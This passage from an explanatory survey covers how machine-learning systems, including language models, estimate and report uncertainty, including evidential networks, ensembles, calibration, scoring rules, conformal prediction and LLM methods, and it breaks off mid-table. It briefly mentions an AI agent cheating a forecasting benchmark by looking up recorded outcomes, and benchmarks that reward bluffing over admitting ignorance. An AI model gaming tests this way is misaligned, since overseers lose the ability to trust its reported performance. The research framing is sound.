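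Similar problems affect the version for predicting quantities, such as the number of minutes an outage will last. The network's four outputs describe a prediction, the noise in the data and the amount of evidence. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that the evidence can shrink to zero without worsening the fit to the data, as long as another output changes to compensate, so the data cannot determine the right amount of evidence.

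Even so, the method gave plausible results in practice, with high epistemic scores far from the training data. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from a cubic curve with added noise. For inputs where a network made large errors early in training, the evidence fell rapidly and stayed low after the errors had shrunk. The epistemic score thus mainly reflected how quickly the network had learned each part of the curve. The noise estimate was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 when the true standard deviation was 3 everywhere. Meinert and colleagues concluded that only comparisons between scores are meaningful.

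Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential networks with a more direct standard. They generated 100 fresh datasets of the same size, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied. The evidential networks' intervals differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no data, and changing λ by orders of magnitude did not fix the mismatch. Jürgens and colleagues describe the second penalty as giving the network a fixed "uncertainty budget" to divide among the training examples. They acknowledge that their own standard depends on the chosen network and training method, so it is not a definitive measure of ignorance, but it does at least respond to the amount of data.

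Defenders have since narrowed their claims. Liu and colleagues show that evidential training follows a generalised form of Bayes' theorem, in which each observation can count for more or less than one case. On this reading, the uncommitted mass legitimately measures spread, but they accept that it does not fall to zero even with infinite data. Their account makes the method mathematically coherent but does not connect the reported number of cases to the actual number. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses the method to estimate the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the criticism but defends the method as a useful heuristic. The model uses early stopping and a penalty that favours spread-out distributions to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point.

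Shen and colleagues suggest keeping the single network but training it on a better target. The designer trains several networks on different random samples of the data, then trains one more to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In tests on two sets of images, this did better than the standard evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting errors. Training the extra networks uses up much of the compute that a single network would save, and the final network can only be as informative as the spread it imitates.

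### When an ensemble agrees for the wrong reason

Members of an ensemble usually share a design, a training method and a dataset, so they can share mistakes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show how a shared mistake can look like random noise. Their test curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are very noisy. Each network predicts both the curve and the amount of noise around it.

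The networks missed the oscillations on the left because their training favoured smooth curves, and they treated the gap between their predictions and the data as noise. They all missed the oscillations in much the same way, so their predictions were similar. The ensemble therefore reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty in that region, where the opposite was true.

The same thing could happen with software changes. Suppose that changes to odd-numbered modules always cause an outage and changes to even-numbered modules never do, but the networks are too simple to represent the pattern. Every member would predict a 50% chance of an outage, and the entropy split would give 1 bit of chance and 0 bits of missing knowledge. The overseer would get a report like A's, even though a better model could predict the outcome with certainty.

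Agreement among an ensemble's networks also doesn't show how much their predictions depend on which data the designers happened to collect. Jiménez and colleagues compared a ten-member ensemble with 200 networks, ten trained on each of 20 fresh datasets from different random starting points. The ensemble's predictions varied less, because all ten members had learned from the same dataset. Resampling the existing data partly corrects this, but it still understated the variation in their tests.

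Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic scores as lower bounds and checking separately for shared mistakes. This is a sensible precaution, but the scores are not guaranteed to be lower bounds. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) analyses simple linear models with more weights than training examples. The data leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and those keep their random starting values. Doubling the scale of the starting values therefore quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even though the data are unchanged. The variance can be larger or smaller than the uncertainty the evidence justifies, depending on a scale that designers normally choose to make training work well.

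### Conflicting definitions

Estimating ignorance is difficult partly because researchers disagree about what they are estimating. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that has narrowed a probability to two possible values, 0% and 100%. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum under the mutual-information definition, because the two remaining possibilities disagree completely, but close to zero under a definition based on how many possibilities remain. A third approach measures how far an input is from the training data, so it cannot be applied without that information.

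Aleatoric uncertainty has competing definitions too. If a designer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain no matter how much data they collect. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better model could. The same choice arises with the odd and even modules, and the label could determine whether anyone tries to improve the model.

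In practice, the two scores often provide little more information than one. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the aleatoric and epistemic scores from a wide range of methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. At the upper end, sorting inputs by either score gives almost the same order. The aleatoric scores were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs. An overseer most needs the second score when two systems, such as A and B, have the same total uncertainty for different reasons, but scores that rise and fall together cannot show that difference.

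Young proved that two of the field's main commitments contradict each other, namely measuring epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and commonly defining it as the part of uncertainty that disappears with more training data. The proof uses a small example that can be retold about software. A company has an old service and a new one. Changes to the old service cause outages at random, half the time. For the new service, a single hidden fact determines whether every change causes an outage or none does, and both possibilities are equally likely. All the company's records come from the old service, and the overseer has to decide on a change to the new one.

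The chance of an outage is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Anyone who knew the hidden fact would know the outcome, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric and the mutual information is 1 bit. But records from the old service contain no information about the hidden fact, so even a million more would leave the uncertainty unchanged. The uncertainty is therefore not epistemic by the common definition, even though a single trial on the new service would remove it.

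Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: chance, missing knowledge that more data of the same kind can supply, and missing knowledge that only a different source of data can supply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had already described epistemic uncertainty as dependent on the available experiments. A defender of the common definition could also reply that "more data" always included data from other sources. Young answers that practitioners use the term more narrowly, to mean more data from the same source. For example, some automated systems respond to a high epistemic score by collecting more data from the usual source, which in this case would waste the whole budget.

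New data can increase the epistemic part of the uncertainty without changing the total. In White's painted coin example, a claim X is as likely to be true as false, and whichever of X and not-X is true is written on the heads side of a fair coin, with the other on tails. Before anyone sees which label landed face up, knowing whether X is true would not help anyone tell whether the coin landed heads, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss is all aleatoric. Once the label is visible, learning whether X is true would settle how the coin landed, so the same bit is all epistemic. A rising epistemic score can therefore mean that the data have provided a way to find the answer.

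### Low scores on unfamiliar inputs

Young also tested whether an ensemble would detect the missing knowledge, using a version of the example with 10% exceptions. In this version, the outage rate for the new service is either 10% or 90%, so the correct epistemic figure is 0.53 bits. An ideal ensemble would produce this figure, with half its members predicting 10% and half 90%. Young trained ensembles of eight networks on many simulated cases, with the hidden fact set at random each time. Early in training, their disagreement was 0.33 bits. By the end it had fallen to 0.0005 bits, although the uncertainty had not changed.

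The networks had learned nothing about the hidden fact. Without that fact, the best single prediction is 50%, and successful training brought every network to it. An overseer would see a result like A's report, with even odds and no sign of missing knowledge, although the evidence is actually much closer to B's.

This limits what an overseer can infer from a low score, but the score is still useful. Suppose 10% of incoming changes are unlike anything in the training data, and an ensemble gives low scores to 95% of the familiar changes and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. A low score then reduces the chance that a change is unfamiliar from 10% to about 3%. This helps an overseer who has no other way to tell. But if the overseer already knows that this is the first change to a new service, a low score is no reason to treat it as familiar.

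For a change that the overseer knows to be unfamiliar, a low epistemic score shows only that the ensemble's members agree, or that a single network's output indicates a lot of evidence. The agreement might reflect a pattern that carries over from the old service to the new one, but it might also come from a shared mistake, a training setting, or all the members defaulting to 50%. The overseer should not treat the low score as a reason to approve the change, but should look for direct evidence from the new service, such as a trial on a test server. A high score is a better reason to act because it justifies a check, although random starting weights can also produce one.

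Better calibration would not remove the problem, because a network that always predicted 50% would, like B, already be perfectly calibrated across many new services of the kind in Young's example.

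## What calibration and scoring rules can detect

Calibration is the usual check on systems that report probabilities because an auditor can test it with only a list of forecasts and outcomes. But a system can pass without any information about individual cases, as System B does wherever half of all software changes cause an outage. A weather forecaster can also pass by giving the yearly frequency of rain as the forecast every morning.

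One way to score a forecast is to penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that, under this rule, the base-rate forecaster's average penalty exceeds the best possible one by the mutual information between a case's description and its outcome. The forecaster misses everything the description could have revealed about the outcome, and a calibration test does not detect this.

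### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score does register it. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts once an auditor groups the cases by the probability stated:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

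- *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of the event in that group.
- *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency.
- *Outcome variance* is the overall frequency times 1 minus itself.

As an example, the table compares three forecasters on System A's record of 200 changes that altered a database and 800 that did not. The informed forecaster states each group's actual outage rate.

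| Forecaster | Forecast if a database is altered | Forecast otherwise | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Informed | 75% | 43.75% | 0 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.234 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 35% | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.253 |

Resolution separates the informed forecaster from the base-rate one, but calibration error does not. The overconfident forecaster distinguishes the same two groups as the informed one, yet gets the worst score of the three because its probabilities are too extreme.

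Resolution measures what a forecaster knows, but not how much more it could have known. Half the changes failed, so the outcome variance is 0.25, whether the outages were random or fully determined by a fact that nobody recorded. A resolution of 0 may therefore mean that nothing could have improved the forecasts, or that the system lacked information that would have improved them.

Dai and colleagues got round this by inventing worlds in which they could calculate the exact probability of each outcome. Their models read short memos about simulated paper submissions, possible leaks by an AI worker, and companies that might default. For example, one company's exact chance of default, given everything in its memo, is 12.3%. For each test case, Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with known outcomes, then compared the models' probabilities with the exact ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6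 Terra came closest on paper submissions and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 on the other two tasks. The method can also expose an AI agent that cheats by looking up the recorded outcomes, because the agent gets every test case right but its accuracy falls below the best achievable level when it is scored against the exact probabilities. Nobody has exact probabilities for real software changes, so an auditor of a working system needs another source of information.

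### Why one outcome per case is not enough

Suppose a system reports a 50% chance of an outage for every change in two batches. In the first batch, each change has an even chance of causing an outage, depending on chance events at the moment of release. In the second, each change has an even chance of containing a fault that always causes an outage and that the system cannot detect. If the company releases each change once, about half of each batch fails, in no predictable order, so no statistic calculated from these results can distinguish the two batches.

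Now suppose the company tries each change twice, on separate servers. The two results agree for 50% of the coin-like changes and for 100% of the others.

The reason is simple algebra. If a change has a true outage probability of p, it fails twice with probability p². The share of single failures in a batch gives the average of p, and the share of double failures gives the average of p². Together they give the variance of p across the batch:

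variance of p = share of double failures − (share of single failures)²

This variance is the part of the Brier score's outcome variance that comes from missing knowledge. The rest, the average of p(1 − p), is due to chance and equals half the rate at which paired results disagree.

| True outage rates behind a report of 50% | Pairs that agree | Variance due to chance | Variance due to missing knowledge |
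|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 67% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |

Laplace's rule gives System B the same 67% after one outage. Someone who expects a single result to move the estimate from 50% to 67% also expects the second result to match the first in 67% of pairs. Paired trials therefore use actual outcomes to test a claim about resilience.

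The answer depends on what differs between the two trials. If both servers carried identical traffic at the same moment, the coin-like changes might also give matching results, so the company has to vary whatever it wants to count as chance between the trials.

### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general standard. Its example is a system that reads X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or it may clearly show whether a cast is needed to anyone who can read it. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan would separate the two situations.

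Higher-order calibration is a standard for systems that report a second-order distribution. A system meets it if, for every report it gives, the reported distribution matches the actual distribution of true probabilities among the cases that received that report. For example, a report that outage rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% is correct if the true rates of the changes that received it are spread that way.

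Nobody observes the true probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues use k-snapshots, sets of k independent outcomes for the same case. With k = 1, the standard reduces to ordinary calibration. With k = 2, it checks the average and the variance, and larger values of k check more of the distribution's shape. For yes-or-no questions, using k outcomes in place of the true probability adds an average error of at most 1/(2√k), or 5 percentage points when k is 100.

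When a system that meets the standard splits its uncertainty by entropy, the aleatoric figure equals the true average for all cases with the same report, and the epistemic figure equals the real spread of probabilities among them. This guarantee holds whatever process produced the data, and ordinary ensembles lack it. If the designer measures aleatoric uncertainty by p(1 − p) instead of entropy, pairs are enough.

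A system can meet the standard with little information. One that always reported the overall mix of outage rates would pass, just as the base-rate forecaster passes the ordinary test. Unlike that forecaster, it would have to disclose the spread of rates, so the overseer could see the extent of its ignorance.

An existing system can meet the standard without retraining. The designer groups cases by the system's original forecast, collects snapshots for each group, and reports the distribution in each group. Under the paper's bound, limiting the error to 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 pairs per group for a yes-or-no question. A comparable bound for a question with ten possible answers requires about 8,000 pairs per group.

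Ahdritz and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least 50 people sorted each photograph into one of ten classes, such as "truck" or "deer". The researchers trained an ordinary network on 45,000 other images and used half of CIFAR-10H to calibrate it. On the other half, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as the snapshots grew, with a clear benefit beyond k = 2. The images with mostly epistemic uncertainty showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, and people found them easy to identify. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were largely blurred or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

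"Chance" in this experiment means disagreement among people. If every doctor misread a type of fracture in the same way, second opinions would always agree, and the system would learn to predict the shared error with no sign of ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues also acknowledge that some outcomes happen only once, such as what happens to a particular patient.

System B presents a further problem, because nobody has snapshots for changes unlike any seen before. An auditor can still check such reports as a class. If a system has reported "no evidence" for 1,000 changes, and the company later tries each one twice, the two results should match about 67% of the time if the flat distribution was right. This tests the system's "no evidence" reports as a group, but reveals little about the next unfamiliar change, which may come from a service that behaves differently from all the others.

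### Predicting pairs

The case of k = 2 came first, in *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), which compares a network to a student in an exam. A student who knows the material gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's paper, so how much a student would gain by looking shows how much they don't know.

They train a network on pairs of independent answers to the same question. It predicts one answer, then predicts the other after seeing the first. For any answer y, the epistemic variance is

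P(y) × (P(y again, having seen y) − P(y))

For a coin known to be fair, seeing heads leaves the chance of heads at 50%, so the variance is 0. For B, seeing one outage raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.167, or 0.083. Johnson and colleagues prove that this variance is correct on average over cases the network cannot distinguish if and only if the network's predictions about pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense.

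The variance also limits how wrong the stated probability can be. In at least 95% of cases with variance V, the true probability is within √(V/0.05) of the estimate. For A, with a variance of 0.00025, that means within about 7 percentage points of 50%. For B the formula gives 129 points, so it doesn't exclude any possible probability.

Johnson and colleagues compared their method with others on CIFAR-10H and on a harder version with extra classes and scrambled image centres. The table shows the variance each method reported and the actual squared error in its probabilities. These two numbers should match. The last row shows the better of their two networks.

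| Method | CIFAR-10H: reported | CIFAR-10H: actual | Harder version: reported | Harder version: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its reported variance did not change. Its ordinary calibration error was 0.03 on both versions, so an overseer could not have detected the increase from either figure. Evidential deep learning, whose counts of evidence Shen and colleagues traced to a training setting, understated its error by a factor of eight or more.

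The method also works on text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with varied true statements, like "That's an even number". A correct sentence may have a low probability because there are many ways to say something true. Suppose the model gives "That is 7" a probability of 2%. If the probability stays at 2% after the model is shown another answer of "That is 7", it was low only because many other true statements were possible. If it rises to 20%, the model was mostly guessing the digit, and the bound on the chance of a false statement is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. The rate of false statements was usually slightly below this bound, and filtering by it removed falsehoods better than filtering by probability alone. But the ratio was sometimes wrong, mostly when the model had produced a malformed sentence, so the check was least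 reliable on unusual outputs, where an overseer would most want it.

### Two checks from 2026

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* how many pairs of outcomes an auditor needs. Their method adds a little random noise to a system's reported probability and variance, then uses the pairs to estimate how far off both are. The estimate's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many. They prove that no method can do much better in this setting.

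Overseers can use the same estimates to correct the reports. Suppose a system reports 50% with a variance of 0.01 for a group of changes, and paired trials show that half of the changes fail on the first trial and 40% fail on both. The correct variance is 0.40 − 0.50², or 0.15, so the system greatly understated its ignorance.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one outcome per case. The auditor groups cases by the whole second-order report and checks that the event's frequency in each group equals the average of the reported distribution. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose changes reported with a narrow distribution and a mean of 50% fail 60% of the time, while an equal number reported with a wide distribution and the same mean fail 40% of the time. The reports pass the ordinary test because the overall failure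 rate is 50%, but they fail Hoarau's because neither group's rate is 50%.

The test cannot verify the spread itself. If half of each system's changes fail, A and B both pass, and they would still pass if they swapped reports. Hoarau describes the condition as checking that the reported variance matches the expected squared error of individual predictions drawn from the distribution. But that error is measured against the group's frequency, so it equals the variance whenever the average is right. Passing therefore supports the reported averages but doesn't indicate how much evidence is behind them.

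### Rewarding honest reports of ignorance

Checking reports after the fact is one way to keep a system honest, and designing rewards that make honesty pay is another. For a single probability, proper scoring rules do this. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The expected penalty is lowest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

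No such rule can reward an honest second-order distribution if it scores each case on only one outcome. Whatever the penalties are, the expected penalty for a report depends only on the forecaster's overall probability of an outage. A and B both put this at 50%, so any given report has the same expected penalty for A as for B. Any report that is best for A is therefore also best for B, and because their honest reports differ, honesty cannot be the only best policy for each.

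Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) reach the same conclusion in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* through a more general theory that covers both yes-or-no questions and predictions of quantities. They acknowledge that their theorems' conditions do not cover every possible penalty, but the argument from equal averages needs no such conditions.

According to Bengs and colleagues, the problem arises because the forecast is a distribution over probabilities, but we observe only a single outcome, never the probability itself. They conclude that learning about one's own ignorance has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences the result. Repeated outcomes partly solve the problem because they show how the probability varies across similar cases.

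A logarithmic scoring rule can penalize each report by −log₂ of the probability it gives to a pair of results. A's report implies a probability of about 1/4 for each of the four possible pairs, while B's gives 1/3 to each matching pair and 1/6 to each mixed pair. If every change has a 1/2 chance of causing an outage, the average penalty is 2 bits for A's report and 2.08 for B's. If the changes' outage rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 2 bits for A's report but 1.92 for B's. Each report therefore gets the lower penalty when it is true. Scoring pairs rewards honesty only about the average and variance of the distribution, so checking other details requires more outcomes per case.

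Intervals are difficult to score for a different reason. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published an impossibility result for scoring imprecise forecasts in 2012, and *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) attributes such results to the forecaster's own indecision. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. Under the Brier score, reporting 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25 whatever the true chance is. Reporting 60% has an expected penalty of 0.26 if the chance is 50% and 0.22 if it is 70%. The forecaster has no basis for ranking these two reports, and the same problem arises when the reports are intervals.

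Singh and colleagues propose that the overseer tell the forecaster how they will turn an interval into a decision, for example by averaging or by assuming the worst, so that the forecaster can judge reports in the same way. Announcing one exact rule would invite manipulation, because a forecaster who knew that only the upper end mattered could put anything at the lower end. The overseer therefore announces several possible rules with a probability for each, and a random draw decides which one determines the score. Singh and colleagues show that an honest interval can then be the uniquely best report.

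This rewards an accurate statement of what the forecaster believes, but it does not ensure that the belief fits the evidence. A system that ignored 1,000 relevant records and sincerely reported [0, 1] would be honest but of little use. Rewards can address that problem if the forecaster can investigate. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) shows that contracts based on predictions can distinguish experts from non-experts when expertise means the ability to gather information and refine beliefs rather than initial knowledge. System B could count as an expert in this sense if it chose informative test runs and learned from them.

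### Credit for "I don't know"

Many tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most leading benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore encourage guessing.

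"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. A model that is 50% sure has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5, or −1 point, if it answers, so it does better to abstain. At exactly 75% confidence, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

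This would discourage bluffing, but "I don't know" could still mean two things. Asked whether a change will cause an outage, A and B are both 50% sure of either answer, so both should abstain. The overseer would learn that neither system can give a reliable yes or no, but not that ten test runs would help only with B. To distinguish them, a grader would have to ask each system how its answer might change with more evidence, and then check that prediction.

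### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that will contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, describe the common "split" version, which has four steps:

1. Train the classifier and set aside some other cases with known outcomes, called calibration cases.
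2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the true answer fits the prediction, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave it.
3. For a new case, calculate the same score for each possible answer. The answer's p-value is (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high)/(1 + the number of calibration cases).
4. Keep every answer whose p-value is above the permitted error rate.

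Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the permitted error rate is 10%. The classifier gives a new change a 50% chance of causing an outage, so "outage" and "no outage" both score 0.5. If 40 calibration cases scored 0.5 or more, each answer has a p-value of 41/100, which is above 10%, so both stay in the prediction set. The result is the same whether the classifier based the 50% on 1,000 comparable changes or none, because the score uses only the probability.

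The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. The true answer's score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores, so it falls in the worst tenth at most 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

The guarantee holds on average, not for each case. If 900 of 1,000 changes are familiar and 100 are not, prediction sets that contain the true answer for 95% of the familiar changes but only 45% of the unfamiliar ones still reach 90% coverage overall. Exchangeability may fail for the first change to a new service, in which case even the average guarantee no longer holds. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) describes overconfidence where data are sparse as a weakness of standard methods and proposes using a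 Bayesian model to widen the intervals there.

According to *CREDO* (2026), which describes a related method, Chau and colleagues originally showed that split conformal prediction implicitly produces a credal set and proposed a way to measure epistemic uncertainty from it. Their revised paper keeps the credal set but withdraws the claim that it can be used to measure epistemic uncertainty. The scores now represent total uncertainty and "do not separate aleatoric and epistemic components."

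Chau and colleagues build the credal set by raising the largest p-value to 1 and treating each p-value as an upper probability. With two possible answers, the width of the interval for an outage then equals the smaller p-value. For example, if the p-value for "outage" is 0.41 and the p-value for "no outage" is larger, the interval for an outage is [0, 0.41].

The interval's width does not measure ignorance. Suppose every change has a 50% chance of failing and the classifier correctly assigns that probability each time. All the scores are 0.5, both answers have a p-value of 1, and the interval is [0, 1], however many cases the company has collected. System A would get the report that belief functions and credal sets reserve for System B. For predictions of quantities, such as the length of an outage, Chau and colleagues prove that common scoring methods produce the same credal set for every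 input once answers are expressed as conformal ranks. No summary of that set can therefore single out an unfamiliar case.

The summaries can still help predict errors. On ImageNetV2, a collection of photographs, Chau and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over different rejection rates. Average accuracy was 88.1% with their best credal summary, 87.1% with the best measure based on prediction-set size, and 86.9% with the classifier's top probability. The advantage depended on how they scored the calibration cases. With three other scoring methods, the top probability beat all the credal summaries in every combination of dataset and model they tried.

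Other researchers build a credal set first and then apply conformal prediction. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers, and *CREDO* does it for predictions of quantities. Any information about ignorance then comes from the credal set, and the conformal step checks only how often the final sets contain the true outcome. If all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake on an unfamiliar case, the credal set for that case could be misleadingly narrow, and the final sets could still contain the true outcome 90% of the time on average.

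## How language models state what they do not know

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The probability it assigns to a sentence is a poor guide to whether the sentence's claim is true, so researchers estimate the model's uncertainty from several of its answers to the same question, from its activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing a text), or from what it says about how sure it is.

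### Ambiguous questions

The best-known measure based on sampled answers is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Ten answers with one meaning give 0 bits, and an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit.

Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century" but not the reverse, so these compatible answers count as a disagreement. The opposite error is more dangerous. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0.

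Semantic entropy also has trouble with ambiguous questions, because it measures total uncertainty. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup?" England and Wales hosted it together. A model that knows this might answer "England" half the time and "Wales" the other half, which gives a semantic entropy of 1 bit. A model that knows nothing about the tournament and guesses between the two countries also scores 1 bit, so an overseer can't tell from the score whether to reword the question or look up the answer. According to *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, measures of total uncertainty become much less reliable when the question is ambiguous.

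Papers on language models usually classify ambiguity as aleatoric, the category for uncertainty that nobody can remove, such as the chance in a fair coin toss. The label is misleading for an overseer, because the person who asked an ambiguous question can remove the ambiguity by saying what they meant.

One way to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge is to have a model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each one. Differences between the versions' answers count as ambiguity, and variation in the answers to a single version counts as missing knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows that missing knowledge also affects the ambiguity measure. For example, "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American series. A model that knows only the American date might give it for both, which hides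 the ambiguity. A model that is guessing might give different dates for two wordings of the same clarification, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. When Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and had a smaller model answer them, detection of ambiguous questions fell by up to 4.2 percentage points on one benchmark.

The proposed method ignores the answers and measures the entropy of the different interpretations. Each method's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random ambiguous question a higher score than a random clear one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Over three benchmarks, the proposed method averaged 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers and about 0.58 for asking the models directly how ambiguous a question was. All three results are weak, and the proposed method does not measure missing knowledge.

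### What activations add

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from them. That property determines what the probe detects in an ambiguous question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes probes that predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, without sampling. Such a probe should give the cricket question a high score even if the model knows both hosts, because the question's semantic entropy is high. The review also describes probes for truthfulness and probes that try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

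A language model's activations can reveal uncertainty that doesn't appear in its sampled answers. In a mathematical example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the sampled answers agree on a wrong result, but the activations resemble those the model produces when it is uncertain. The paper shows that, as with other neural networks, the same uncertainty can count as epistemic under one measurement and aleatoric under another.

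Many commercial models return only text, so most overseers cannot see activations. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only text, using four models and four sets of questions. No method was best under all conditions, but combinations of several signals did well under most.

### Asking for prices, intervals and possibilities

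People usually ask a model to state its uncertainty as a single confidence figure, which cannot distinguish System A from System B. Yang and colleagues wrote four prompts to get more information than this. Each prompt applies to a list of candidate answers, which the model supplies if the question is open-ended.

- *Betting prices.* The model states the most it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a given answer is correct. The prices must add up to $1.
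- *Probability intervals.* The model gives the smallest probability it considers plausible for each answer and the largest it considers defensible. The lower figures may not add up to more than 1.
- *Credal set.* One model answers several times, or several models answer once each, with ordinary probabilities. The lowest and highest figures for each answer become its bounds.
- *Possibility.* The model rates from 0 to 1 how plausible each answer is, and how plausible it is that the correct answer is missing from the list. The ratings need not add up to 1.

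For the prices and intervals, a program checks the totals and asks again if they break the rules. The entropy of the prices is meant to measure ambiguity, and the other three prompts are meant to measure missing knowledge. For a single answer, the measure of missing knowledge is the width of its interval. For a whole question, it is

1 − the sum of the lower probabilities of all the answers

The score is the share of probability that the model has not assigned to any particular answer. For a yes-or-no question, it equals the width of the interval. If England and Wales each get an interval of [0.45, 0.55], the score is 0.1. If each gets [0.05, 0.95], the score is 0.9, although the betting prices could be 50 cents each in both cases. The format can therefore express the difference between A and B, provided the model fills it in correctly.

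The possibility prompt is scored differently, by dividing the second-highest rating by the highest. Unlike the intervals, it lets the model signal that the list may be incomplete. But if England and Wales both get a rating of 0.9, the score is 1, the maximum, even if the model knows that both answers are right. A high score can therefore result from an ambiguous question rather than from ignorance.

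### The letter-shifting test

To check whether the prompts separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Yang and colleagues invented a task in which they could vary each kind alone. A hidden rule moves every letter of a word 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini some worked examples and asked it to transform a new word.

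In the examples, each output letter has a fixed chance of appearing in lower case. The researchers accept any mixture of capitals and lower case as correct, so a higher chance makes more answers valid without making the rule less certain. More examples give the model more evidence about the rule but do not change how often the random lower-case letters appear.

| Report | More random lower-case letters (80 examples) | More examples (25% lower case) |
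|---|---|---|
| Single confidence figure, as uncertainty | Rises | Stays high |
| Betting prices | Rises | Not reported |
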